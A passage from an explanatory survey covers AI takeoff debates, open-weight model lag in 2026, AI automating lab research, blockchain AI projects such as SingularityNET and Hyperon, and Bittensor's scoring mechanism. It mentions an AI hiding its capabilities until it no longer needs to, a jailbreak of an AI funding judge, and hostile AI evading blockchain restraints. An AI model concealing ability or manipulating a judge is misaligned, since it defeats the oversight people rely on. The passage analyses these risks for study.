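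Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so the feedback from self-improvement will build up visibly. Yudkowsky doubted that people would see much, because regulation could keep half-good systems off the market and a capable AI might hide its ability until it no longer needed to. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

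A gradual takeoff may not be shared, because the same lead in time produces a larger gap in wealth as growth speeds up, even without a sudden jump. A country that trails the leader by six months is about 1.4% poorer if output doubles every 25 years. The same delay leaves it 8% poorer if output doubles every four years and 29% poorer if it doubles every year.

### Services instead of agents

Drexler, who had proposed markets of programs with Miller in 1988, questioned whether the winner had to be an agent at all. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a model called comprehensive AI services. In this model, companies build AI systems to perform tasks, and a system that translates better than any human still only translates. Developing AI is also a set of tasks, and as companies automate them, the technology improves faster and faster. The improvement is spread across many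 tools, teams and datasets, and no program has to rewrite itself.

In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, which can produce a new service for whatever task comes up. Agents are one kind of product it makes. Drexler expected self-modifying agents to lose their value as they became easier to build, since the world would by then already have equally capable services.

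The main reply is that combined services may behave like one agent. Suppose a firm uses one service to propose plans, another to predict their results, a third to carry out the best plan and a fourth to report what happened, then feeds the report back to the first. None of the four has a broad goal, but the loop pursues the firm's goal over months, adjusting as it goes. If human checks between the steps slow it down, the firm has a commercial reason to remove them. Services may also merge. In the Economy of Minds experiments, the executor took over the verifiers' work once its instructions were good enough.

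Drexler answered some of this by arguing that a group of rational agents need not act as though it had a single set of preferences, that rival services can check one another, and that collusion between them is fragile. He also thought competition gives firms little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. But he wrote that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a system of services need further study, and that the services could help people build dangerous agents.

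### A toy model of the lead

Much of the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky comes down to two rates, and a toy model shows how they interact. Let capability mean the amount of research a system can do in a year. Let G be the gap between the leader and its followers in powers of ten, so that G = 1 is a tenfold lead and G = 2 a hundredfold lead. By its own efforts the leader grows faster than the followers by d powers of ten a year. The followers also copy, buy and learn from the leader, which closes the gap at a rate of s per year:

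dG/dt = d − sG

The gap stops changing when the two terms are equal, at G = d/s. If s = 2 and the leader suddenly lost its extra growth, the followers would close about 86% of the gap in the next year. The table gives the settled lead for a few values and how far behind in time the followers would be, assuming they gain one power of ten a year without any help from the leader.

| Leader's extra growth, d | Closing rate, s | Settled gap, d/s | Leader's advantage | Followers' delay |
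|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3-fold | 3 months |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 100,000-fold | 5½ months |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 3-fold | 17 days |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 100-fold | 12 months |

In the second row, progress speeds up but leakage does not, and the lead becomes enormous. In the third row, leakage speeds up as much as the leader does, and the lead is no bigger than before. So in this model, Yudkowsky and Hanson could agree on how quickly an AI would improve itself and still disagree about the outcome, because they could disagree about whether leakage would keep pace.

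There are reasons to expect either. Followers can use AI to study and imitate the leader's products, and they can learn more from a better product. But building a data centre or hiring a rival's staff takes months, however good the software becomes. A leader can also cut s by keeping its work secret. If it could bring s to zero, for instance by disabling its rivals, the gap would widen by d every year.

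The delay alone is poor evidence of how large the leader's advantage is. From the first row of the table to the second, the advantage grows from 3-fold to 100,000-fold, but the delay grows only from three months to five and a half. In this model the delay can never exceed 1/s, which is six months when s = 2.

A short burst of growth would also be enough for the leader to pull far ahead. If it started with a 3-fold lead, with d at 10 and s at 2, it would be about 190 times as capable as its followers after three months and 2,200 times after six.

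Among other simplifications, the model treats all followers alike and assumes that capability has no ceiling. If the leader hit a ceiling, the followers would halve the gap about every four months, and the lead would matter only if the leader had already used it to gain a decisive advantage. A lead in research ability may also matter less than it appears if factories and physical experiments slow everyone down.

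### The public gap in 2026

Comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with proprietary ones shows over time how quickly followers catch up. For each major open release, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on November 4, 2026 with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on December 3, so the delay had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

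The releases Raschka lists show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses a different index and gives similar average delays of about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. In cybersecurity the delay was longer, at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cybersecurity delay for two slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

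These figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz likewise thought that the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and guessed that it was about six months behind overall.

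The toy model gives a rough upper limit on s for a given delay. If the gap has settled, the limit is 3 for a delay of four months and about 1.8 for a delay of six and a half months. If half of the leader's growth is extra growth that followers could not have managed alone, these limits fall by half. So the value of 2 in the table's first two rows is plausible, though perhaps a little high.

But the lead in capability can grow even if the delay stays the same. Mowshowitz observed that the gap had shrunk in months but that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the two years before. If progress doubles in speed, a four-month delay represents as much progress as an eight-month delay did before.

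### Why the followers stay close

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attributes the short delay to data. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, he argues that models have improved mainly because companies train them on more and better examples, including expert work on hundreds of narrow skills. A follower can extract much of this by querying the leader's public service and training on the answers, a practice called distillation. It cannot extract training tricks or details of a model's design in the same way, so Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if the tricks were driving most of the progress. If he is right, modern AI looks more like Hanson's large stock of knowledge than like Yudkowsky's single decisive design.

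ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists other ways Chinese companies benefit from American work. They can adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, train on the same specialised datasets more cheaply, read researchers' blog posts, or benefit from spies and party gossip. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind and would be about twice as far behind, at 13 to 14 months, if it could not follow American companies.

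Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives more weight to methods than Patel does. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, though compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Patel and Kaplan may disagree less than they seem to, because any measure of capability per unit of compute is likely to count better training data as a gain in efficiency.

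Kaplan's comparisons also show that a change of method can produce a jump. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can greatly raise ability without changing the loss.

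This was the kind of large, crucial step that Yudkowsky's view predicts, but it did not produce a lasting leader. DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable model that rivalled o1, came out only 130 days behind the proprietary frontier. Algorithms cost less to copy than data centres, but Kaplan's finding supports a shared takeoff only as long as competitors can find out what the algorithms are.

### AI in the leading labs' own research

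The feedback loop debated in 2008, in which AI helps to develop AI, has now begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes several indicators, including the share of AI research that AI performs. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and taken part in more than 90% of it.

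The evaluation group METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up, and that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic has not released.

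Christiano's prediction that mediocre self-improvement would come first looks right so far. Yudkowsky can point out that the growth rate itself has since risen, and that some abilities appeared without warning along a smooth curve. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, charts a steady fall in the loss of the company's models, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged at the lower end of that range, and Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that they would.

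The evidence on Drexler's model is mixed. Anthropic has monitored more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once, so self-improvement does take place across a large system of tools and people. But one company owns all of those agents, and general-purpose agents do much of the work, whereas Drexler treated agents as a product of the system rather than what drives it.

Other companies can also use AI in their research, so a follower whose models are four months behind gets roughly the same help four months later. But if growth keeps accelerating, the leader improves more in each successive four months, and the follower falls further behind in capability even though the delay stays the same.

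### What the leading labs hold back

All the public comparisons leave out unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Anthropic used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Raschka's figure of 93 days therefore probably underestimates the real gap. Nobody outside the companies can tell by how much, and the companies behind the open models may also have stronger unreleased models.

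A local takeoff also requires one project to be far ahead of all the others, not just ahead of open models. Mills reports recent breakthroughs at both OpenAI and Anthropic. As of November 2026, at least two companies were at the front, and Mills does not suggest that either had pulled far ahead of the other.

The leaders are also trying to stop leaks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, saying that full disclosure "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". Some information still gets out. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures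 even though they help competitors, because he thought shared safety standards were more urgent, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's.

Some people at the labs want to go further and keep the strongest models for internal use only, because they doubt that anyone can release them safely. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies delayed new models by another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap would probably stay the same or widen. But the lead would appear to shrink in a calculation like Raschka's, because open models would catch up with a public frontier that had stopped advancing.

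## Proposals to put advanced AI on a blockchain, 2017 to 2026

SingularityNET, which published its founding paper in 2017, is a blockchain marketplace where developers sell AI services to people and to other programs. It is intended as an alternative to companies keeping their strongest models to themselves, which leaves outsiders with no say over those models. Its chief executive, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, also wants it to support artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. In an interview with the podcast London Futurists, he called for a decentralised, democratically controlled infrastructure for AGI, and for AGI development to be "more like Linux or the Internet than Windows".

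### A marketplace for AI services

Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, a review of the main projects in the field, describes how the marketplace works.

1. A developer runs a model on an ordinary server and lists the service in a registry on the blockchain.
2. A customer puts tokens in escrow in a smart contract.
3. The customer sends requests directly to the developer's server. A payment channel bundles the charges, so the blockchain does not have to record each request.
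4. The developer collects the total in a single transaction.

If Ana buys 500 translations from Ben, the blockchain may record only her deposit and one payment to him. Services can also buy from one another, much as Miller and Drexler imagined in 1988. For example, a program that summarises foreign news might pay another to translate the articles.

Projects like this aim to move control of AI away from large companies, let people own their data and avoid any single point of failure. Mafrur reviews how far they achieve these aims. Of the ten AI tokens in the review's main comparison, seven belong to projects that do all their computing off the blockchain, and two combine off-chain computing with some on-chain code or checks. Only Cortex runs AI models on the chain, and few people use it. In SingularityNET, the blockchain handles listings, payments and reputation, while the models run on outside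 servers.

A service that runs off the chain can still be decentralised, since thousands of independent people could own the servers, but customers have to trust those people. A seller could advertise a large model and answer with a cheaper one, and an escrow contract would not detect the switch. Mafrur describes possible remedies, including cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer. So far these proofs work only for small models. Secure chips can also certify a computation, but customers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Neither method can check whether the answer is good.

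Mafrur also found little use of these marketplaces. Many of their services resemble ones already available elsewhere, sometimes for free. Token prices are a poor measure of usefulness, because AI-related tokens rose as much as 41% in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which does not run on any of these networks.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Supporters of decentralised AI cite the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models as evidence that central control is dangerous. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that the order covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic switched both models off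 for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Bove (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

Officials had told Anthropic that they acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness was narrow and said it probably also affected other public models.

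A blockchain marketplace could have helped customers only if it sent their requests to a copy of the model held by someone other than Anthropic. People can already download open-weight models without a blockchain, but a blockchain would add a way to find and pay strangers who run the copies, which a government might find hard to block. That would also make it hard to withdraw a model that really was dangerous.

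### Goertzel's case for an AGI that nobody owns

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel argues that an open, decentralised network is the safest route to AGI. He thinks decentralisation prevents some failures but allows others, so its safety depends on seven conditions, which he calls "hinges".

One question is whether AGI will need giant data centres. Anthropic wants to preserve the option of a pause in frontier AI, with each lab able to verify that the others have stopped. That is practical only if advanced AI depends on large installations that inspectors can find. Goertzel's system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolving programs, and his team designed it to run on ordinary machines in many places. If such a system reached AGI, nobody could confine AGI to controlled sites, and people could choose only among different kinds of dispersed system.

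Goertzel then argues that his network would do well on the other hinges. People could read Hyperon's chains of reasoning, whereas they can only infer a neural network's goals from its behaviour. They could therefore watch a takeoff as it happened, whatever its speed. Thousands of independent observers could spot attacks and respond to them. The network would improve as more people joined, so it would stay ahead of anyone who broke away. It would pursue some blend of its participants' goals, while companies serve their shareholders and governments seek their own dominance.

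Much of this depends on Hyperon, or something like it, reaching AGI first. Goertzel claims only that his team may soon outperform the big companies' language models in some practical ways. The strongest models of 2026 come from companies with enormous data centres. If AGI needs data centres on that scale, inspectors could find them, and Goertzel would lose his reason for thinking dispersal is inevitable. It is also unclear how much of Hyperon's reasoning people could follow in practice if it ran to millions of steps.

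The blend of goals might not serve most people either. Goertzel concedes that the best-funded participants distort open networks and that large token holders can take control of the networks' votes. He calls this an unsolved engineering problem.

### Making the network hard to copy

The argument also depends on whether someone can copy the AGI and run it alone. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel concedes that people could take the shared system, "fine-tune out the beneficial goals" and substitute their own. He imagines a terrorist group with an AI only a tenth as intelligent as the network, but still able to design a biological weapon that kills most of humanity.

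He first answers that a copy would lack the live network's shared knowledge and many cooperating agents. He admits that a state might be able to rebuild enough of this, so he adds a second defence, secret sharing, which splits a piece of data among many machines.

For example, suppose the secret is 7. A line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step passes through 10, 13 and 16, and each of three machines gets one of those numbers. Any two machines can redraw the line and find where it starts, but one machine cannot, because a line through a single point could start anywhere.

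The machines can also calculate with secrets that none of them knows. Suppose they hold a second secret, 5, as 7, 9 and 11. Each machine adds its two numbers, and they get 17, 22 and 27. Those points lie on a line that starts at 12, which is the sum of the two secrets. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so a single share gives nothing away.)

Goertzel would use this method to protect the part of Hyperon that chooses which reasoning step to take next, which he considers the hardest part of making logic-based AI work at scale. The machines would compute each choice together, and no single machine would ever hold the whole component. The rest of the system would run normally, because computing on shared secrets takes a lot of computation.

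The aim is to keep the best system an attacker could assemble from stolen or imitated parts on a given budget below the level of capability at which it could cause a catastrophe, even if the full network is far above that level. But nobody knows where that level is, and the capability an attacker could reach on the same budget will probably rise as computing gets cheaper.

Goertzel also describes ways the protection could fail:

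- An attacker could use distillation to build an imitation from the network's answers.
- A Sybil attacker could pose as the group of machines with authority to use the protected component.
- A genuine group could use it for something harmful.
- One careless debugging log could reveal it.
- Early on, the network would have little protection, because it would not yet have built up the knowledge that a copy would lack.

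The remedy also weakens his case for openness. He favours Hyperon partly because people can inspect its reasoning, but they could not read the component that steers it. His planned audit records and human review would restore some visibility. Copying also has a benefit, since people who dislike how others run an open project can leave with a copy. If a network stayed ahead of every rival and nobody could usefully copy it, it would come close to Bostrom's singleton. If a faction then gained control of its votes, members would have no comparable network to move to.

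### The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

Goertzel's plan relies on a new blockchain called ASI Chain, which SingularityNET is building as part of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. SingularityNET formed the alliance in March 2024 with Fetch.ai, a developer of software agents, and Ocean Protocol, a data marketplace. The three wanted to unite their projects under one token, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

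Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean used Fetch.ai's FET as the base for their combined token instead of launching a new one. From July 1, 2024, holders of SingularityNET's AGIX and Ocean's OCEAN could exchange each token for about 0.433 FET, according to The Weal's *FET and AI Tokens Finalize Merger Into Super-Token Ecosystem* (2026). The exchange was voluntary. The partners planned to rename the combined token ASI, but Mafrur found that it still traded as FET in April 2025. CUDOS, a network for renting computing power, joined after votes in September 2024.

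Ocean left the Superintelligence Alliance on October 9, 2025, saying that it needed independent control of its token's economics. By then, holders had exchanged 81% of OCEAN tokens, according to Ergin's *Ocean Protocol Foundation Reshapes Strategy by Exiting AI Alliance*. The alliance's board suspended the exchange of tokens, saying that Ocean appeared to have broken its contracts. A company's board could therefore stop the exchange without a vote of token holders.

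On November 4, 2025, Fetch.ai and three token holders sued Ocean and its founders in New York. They allege that the defendants misled the community about the independence of OceanDAO, an organisation tied to Ocean, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*. Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* reports that the suit accuses the defendants of making more than $100 million by dumping tokens. In February 2026 the founders asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. Blockworks' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Transparency Filing* lists the case as pending.

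Whatever the court decides, the shared token gave each partner a reason to sell, because a large sale lowers the price for everyone while the seller bears only part of the loss. The alliance has to solve this coordination problem among its members before it can attempt the much harder one of coordinating a superintelligence.

Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS remain in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Blockworks reports that people who stake FET can vote on changes to Fetch.ai's blockchain, but it found no published right for them to direct the companies' other decisions or share in revenue.

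*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports tests of Agentverse, the alliance's platform for running agents and helping them find and pay one another. Its registry held more than 36,000 agents in early 2026, though a registered agent may do very little. Of the 204 functions that the platform's documentation listed for outside software to call, 29 worked fully with a standard key, 15 needed extra permissions or details, and many others were not yet available. ASI Chain was still a test network in the second quarter of 2026, with a full launch planned for late in the year, so Goertzel's safeguards had not been tested on a live network.

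### Transaction costs as a restraint on a hostile AI

Other proposals would use blockchains to contain a hostile AI instead of hosting a friendly one. Cannon (2024), in *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton*, calls singletons the greatest threat to humanity's future and wants to spread authority more widely, as the separation of powers does in the US government. Cannon thinks blockchains are the most promising source of new ways to do this, but does not yet know the details.

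In a more specific version, all money, contracts and records would be on blockchains, so a hostile AI would have to pay a fee for every action. However clever it was, it could not seize the network without acquiring a majority of its stake or computing power.

Fees would be a weak restraint. The AI could do its computing on ordinary hardware and pay only for its transactions. A flat fee high enough to discourage a million-dollar theft would also stop people from making small purchases, and a percentage fee would still leave the thief with most of the money. Fees do work against attacks that need huge numbers of cheap actions, such as spam.

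The need for a majority of the stake is a stronger obstacle, but an AI with something useful to sell could earn tokens gradually and spread them over many accounts. It could also persuade or bribe existing holders. Nobody has found an easy solution to the mathematical problems behind blockchain signatures, but nobody has proved that none exists, and a superintelligence might find one. An AI that controlled power stations or weapons would have little need to alter a ledger.

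Blockchains could also help a hostile AI. Banks usually ask customers to prove their identity, but any program can create a blockchain account and start receiving money. Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that software already carries out financial transactions with no human involved.

Smart contracts look more useful for limiting agents that people deploy on purpose. Suppose an agent's money is in a contract that releases up to 100 tokens a day immediately and delays larger payments for a week. However clever the agent is, it cannot get the money sooner unless the contract has a bug or someone else has the power to change it. The owner has a week to notice and cancel a large payment. But the contract controls only that money, so the agent could still do harm in other ways.

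### AI as a participant and AI as a judge

In a 2024 essay, Buterin distinguished systems in which an AI takes part from those in which an AI applies the rules, and he was much more wary of the second kind. If a participant, such as a program that trades on a blockchain exchange, misjudges a price, its owner loses money and a better trader can profit by correcting the mistake. When an AI that applies the rules, for example by deciding who receives a grant, makes a mistake, it harms everyone who relies on it.

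People also have a direct incentive to fool a judge. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, Buterin warned in September 2025 that if an AI allocated funding, people would put a jailbreak plus "gimme all the money" in as many places as they could. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its instructions or safeguards.

If the judge's model is public, an attacker can run a private copy, try thousands of applications on it and submit only the one that works. Keeping the model secret makes this harder, but everyone then has to trust the operators, and people use blockchains largely to avoid that kind of trust.

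Buterin prefers an approach he calls info finance. Anyone can enter a model in an open market, anyone can ask for a spot check, and a human jury decides the result.

Juries are slow, though, and may not be able to judge the quality of AI work. A network that pays for AI work continuously needs far more judgements than juries could provide. Bittensor pays one group of participants to score the work of another.

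## Bittensor, a blockchain market that pays for AI work, 2021 to 2026

Bittensor is the largest live attempt to pay strangers for AI work through a blockchain. It consists of subnets, separate markets that each pay for one kind of work, such as answering prompts, storing files or producing trading signals. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. The blockchain regularly combines the scores and pays both groups in newly created tokens. Because the blockchain cannot check the scores itself, much of Bittensor's design is meant to make dishonest scoring unprofitable.

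### From ranked language models to subnets

Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, had the idea for Bittensor in 2016 and founded it in 2019 with the computer scientist Ala Shaabana, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, a Swiss introduction to the network. They sold no tokens in advance and reserved none for themselves, so every token was first issued as a reward for taking part. Early participants could still build up large holdings while few others were competing for the rewards.

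In the original design, AI models ranked each other. *Incentivizing Intelligence*, a 2022 paper by Steeves, Shaabana and colleagues, describes how each participant ran a language model, queried other participants' models and learned how much each one's answers helped its own model predict text. Each participant then submitted its rankings to the blockchain, which paid those ranked highly. Steeves and Shaabana hoped the market would reward any model that added useful information, including small ones with a niche.

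The paper dates the official launch to November 2021, although CVJ.CH gives January of that year. When it was written, the network had 4,096 participants, whose models had 500 billion parameters in total. The average was about 122 million each, roughly the size of a small GPT-2 model, so the total was a poor measure of what the network could do. The rankings did favour stronger models, with GPT-J (6 billion parameters) scoring about 50 times as high as GPT-2 (117 million).

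Bittensor moved to its own blockchain in March 2023 and introduced subnets that October. Anyone can pay a fee to register a subnet, and its owner decides what miners must do and how validators should test them. A subnet was long limited to 256 participants, and the lowest earners lose their places to newcomers. CoinGape's *Grayscale Advances Plans to List Bittensor ETF on NYSE Arca* reports that a recent update raised the limit to 2,500.

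Subnets let the network pay for many kinds of work, but they gave their owners considerable influence. If an owner designs a poor test, honest validators will still reward the miners who are best at passing it.

### How scores become payments

A calculation called Yuma Consensus turns the scores into payments, by default every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the formulas, in which S(i) is validator i's share of the stake in a subnet and W(i,j) is the weight validator i gives to miner j. Each validator's weights add up to 1. Σ means a sum over all validators or over all miners.

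1. The chain sets a benchmark for each miner, which is the highest weight that validators with at least half of the stake support.

   K(j) = the largest w for which validators with W(i,j) ≥ w hold at least 50% of the stake

2. It clips every weight above the benchmark down to the benchmark.

   C(i,j) = the smaller of W(i,j) and K(j)

3. It adds up each miner's clipped weights, counting each validator in proportion to its stake. The miner's share of the miners' rewards is its share of the total.

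   R(j) = Σ S(i) × C(i,j), and M(j) = R(j) / Σ R

4. It gives each validator a bond in each miner. A bond is a claim on part of the validators' rewards, and it depends on how much of the miner's clipped support came from that validator.

   ΔB(i,j) = S(i) × C(i,j) / Σ S × C(j)

   New bond B(i,j) = 0.1 × ΔB(i,j) + 0.9 × old bond

5. It pays each validator according to its bonds and to how well the miners it backed have done.

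   D(i) = Σ B(i,j) × M(j)

Because of the 0.9 in step 4, a bond takes about seven rounds to move halfway to a new level. A validator who spots a good miner early therefore holds a larger bond for some time than those who spot it later, which is meant to reward validators for searching.

Subnet owners can adjust some of these rules. One setting, β, mixes the original and clipped weights in step 4, giving (1 − β) × W(i,j) + β × C(i,j). The default, β = 1, uses only the clipped weights, but an owner might choose a lower value to avoid punishing validators who back an unfamiliar miner. Some subnets also use a newer method of calculating bonds.

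### A validator who cheats

Suppose three honest validators and one colluding validator score two miners, A and B. The colluder owns B, or takes bribes from its owner, and gives B the highest possible weight.

| Validator | Stake | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on B after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 45 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Honest 2 | 15 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Honest 3 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
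| Colluder | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Without clipping, A's total would be 45 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.9 = 61.5, and B's would be 4.5 + 3 + 1 + 30 = 38.5. B would collect 38.5% of the miners' rewards, although no honest validator gave it more than 20%.

B's benchmark is the highest weight with enough support. Only the colluder, with 30% of the stake, supports a weight of 1. The second honest validator also supports 0.2, but that brings support to only 45%, which is too little. All four validators support 0.1, so the chain clips every weight on B to 0.1. A's benchmark is 0.9, because validators with 55% of the stake support it, so A's weights stay the same. B's total falls to 10 and its share to 10/71.5, or 14.0%.

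The colluder also loses most of its validator income. The next table compares what it could earn in different cases once the bonds have settled.

| Case | B's share of miners' rewards | Colluder's share of validators' rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Colluder cheats, no clipping | 38.5% | 30.0% |
| Colluder cheats, with clipping | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Colluder scores A 0.9 and B 0.1, with clipping | 10.2% | 30.5% |
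| Colluder has 55% of the stake and cheats, with clipping | 100% | 91.0% |

Without clipping, the colluding validator would lose no rewards by cheating, but with clipping it gives up 26 percentage points of its own reward share to raise B's by about four. Miners and validators normally receive equal pots, so someone who owned both B and the colluding validator would collect 9.1% of the combined rewards by cheating and 20.3% by scoring honestly.

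The protection depends completely on an honest majority, as the last row shows. In that row the colluder holds 55% of the stake, and the honest validators are assumed to hold the other 45% in the same proportions as before. The colluder's stake alone is enough to set B's benchmark at 1. Only 45% of the stake supports any weight on A, so A's benchmark is zero and it earns nothing, however good its work is.

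### How a minority can become a majority

A colluding group with less than half of the stake can still gain a majority over time. Bittensor's analysis assumes that participants keep their rewards as stake, so a group's voting power grows if its share of the rewards is larger than its share of the stake.

The group's best strategy is to do some useful work. With 40% of the stake, for example, it can run miners that produce some of the subnet's value, and its validators can give those miners high weights and all the others nothing. A benchmark for one of the group's miners then needs support from only another 10% of the total stake, which can come from the most generous honest validators, holding a sixth of the honest stake. A benchmark for an honest miner needs support from honest validators holding 50% of the total stake, out of their combined 60%, so the least generous of them set it. The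 group gains more when honest validators disagree more, because the gap between their high and low weights is wider.

Bittensor ran random simulations of 512 participants, 64 of them validators, to find how much value honest participants must produce to keep their share. With 60% of the stake, they had to produce 60% of the value when honest validators gave similar miners identical scores. The requirement rose to 67% when scores typically varied by 20% of their average, and to 73% when they varied by 40%. Bittensor writes that variation in real subnets usually falls between 20% and 40%. It compares the risk to a 51% attack on Bitcoin, and writes that a group with 40% of the stake that produces 30% of the value could eventually take over a subnet.

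The formulas also reward agreement instead of accuracy, so a validator can do well by copying other validators' weights without testing anything. Since July 2024, according to CVJ.CH, subnets have been able to encrypt the weights and reveal them later, which makes copying harder. But old weights are a good guess at the new ones wherever the ranking changes slowly, so some incentive to copy probably remains.

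### Who held the stake before 2025

Bittensor depends on an honest majority of stake, so it matters how many people hold that majority. For *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) collected 6.66 million daily records of wallets' stake, rewards and scores, covering all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 12, 2025. Both work for FLock.io, a rival decentralised AI company, so they have an interest in finding weaknesses in Bittensor, but they took their data from public records.

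In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. The richest 1% held less than half in only three subnets. Part of this imbalance comes from the design, because the formulas do not require miners to hold any stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66%.

In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. That percentage is low partly because it counts every wallet that appeared over the period, more than 10,000 in some subnets, and most of those cannot have been present at the same time. In the daily, weekly and monthly snapshots, the typical figure was 1% to 2%, or three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256 participants. Any such group could have dictated the rewards as the 55% colluder did. Older and larger subnets were less concentrated.

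One person may control several wallets, which would make the true concentration worse. But many holders delegate their stake to a validator for a share of its earnings, so a large validator may represent thousands of people who can withdraw their stake.

Lui and Sun also found that rewards followed stake more closely than performance. The correlation between stake and rewards was 0.80 to 0.95 for validators and 0.50 to 0.80 for miners, where 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no such relationship. For miners, the correlation between performance and rewards was only 0.10 to 0.30.

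The formulas are designed to tie validators' rewards closely to their stake. If everyone agrees on the weights, each validator's reward is exactly proportional to its stake. The finding about miners would be more damaging, since their stake does not appear in the formulas. But higher earnings may partly explain miners' larger stakes, because miners who keep their earnings staked will have more stake if they have earned more.

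However, Lui and Sun used a weak measure of miners' performance, a score called trust. Bittensor defines trust as the share of a miner's support that survives clipping, so it measures agreement among validators. In the example, A's trust is 100% and B's is 26%. But a miner to whom every validator gives a weight of 0.01 also has a trust of 100%, because there is nothing to clip. That miner earns very little because the validators agree that its work is poor. A low correlation between trust and rewards could therefore occur whether or not the market pays accurately for quality. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the chain no longer calculates this score, so nobody can repeat the same test on new data.

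Lui and Sun's preferred remedy is to cap the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, the cap raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1% or 2% to about 20%. But it brings back the Sybil problem, since a large holder could spread its stake over many wallets and pay only the extra registration fees.

### Letting the market set each subnet's reward

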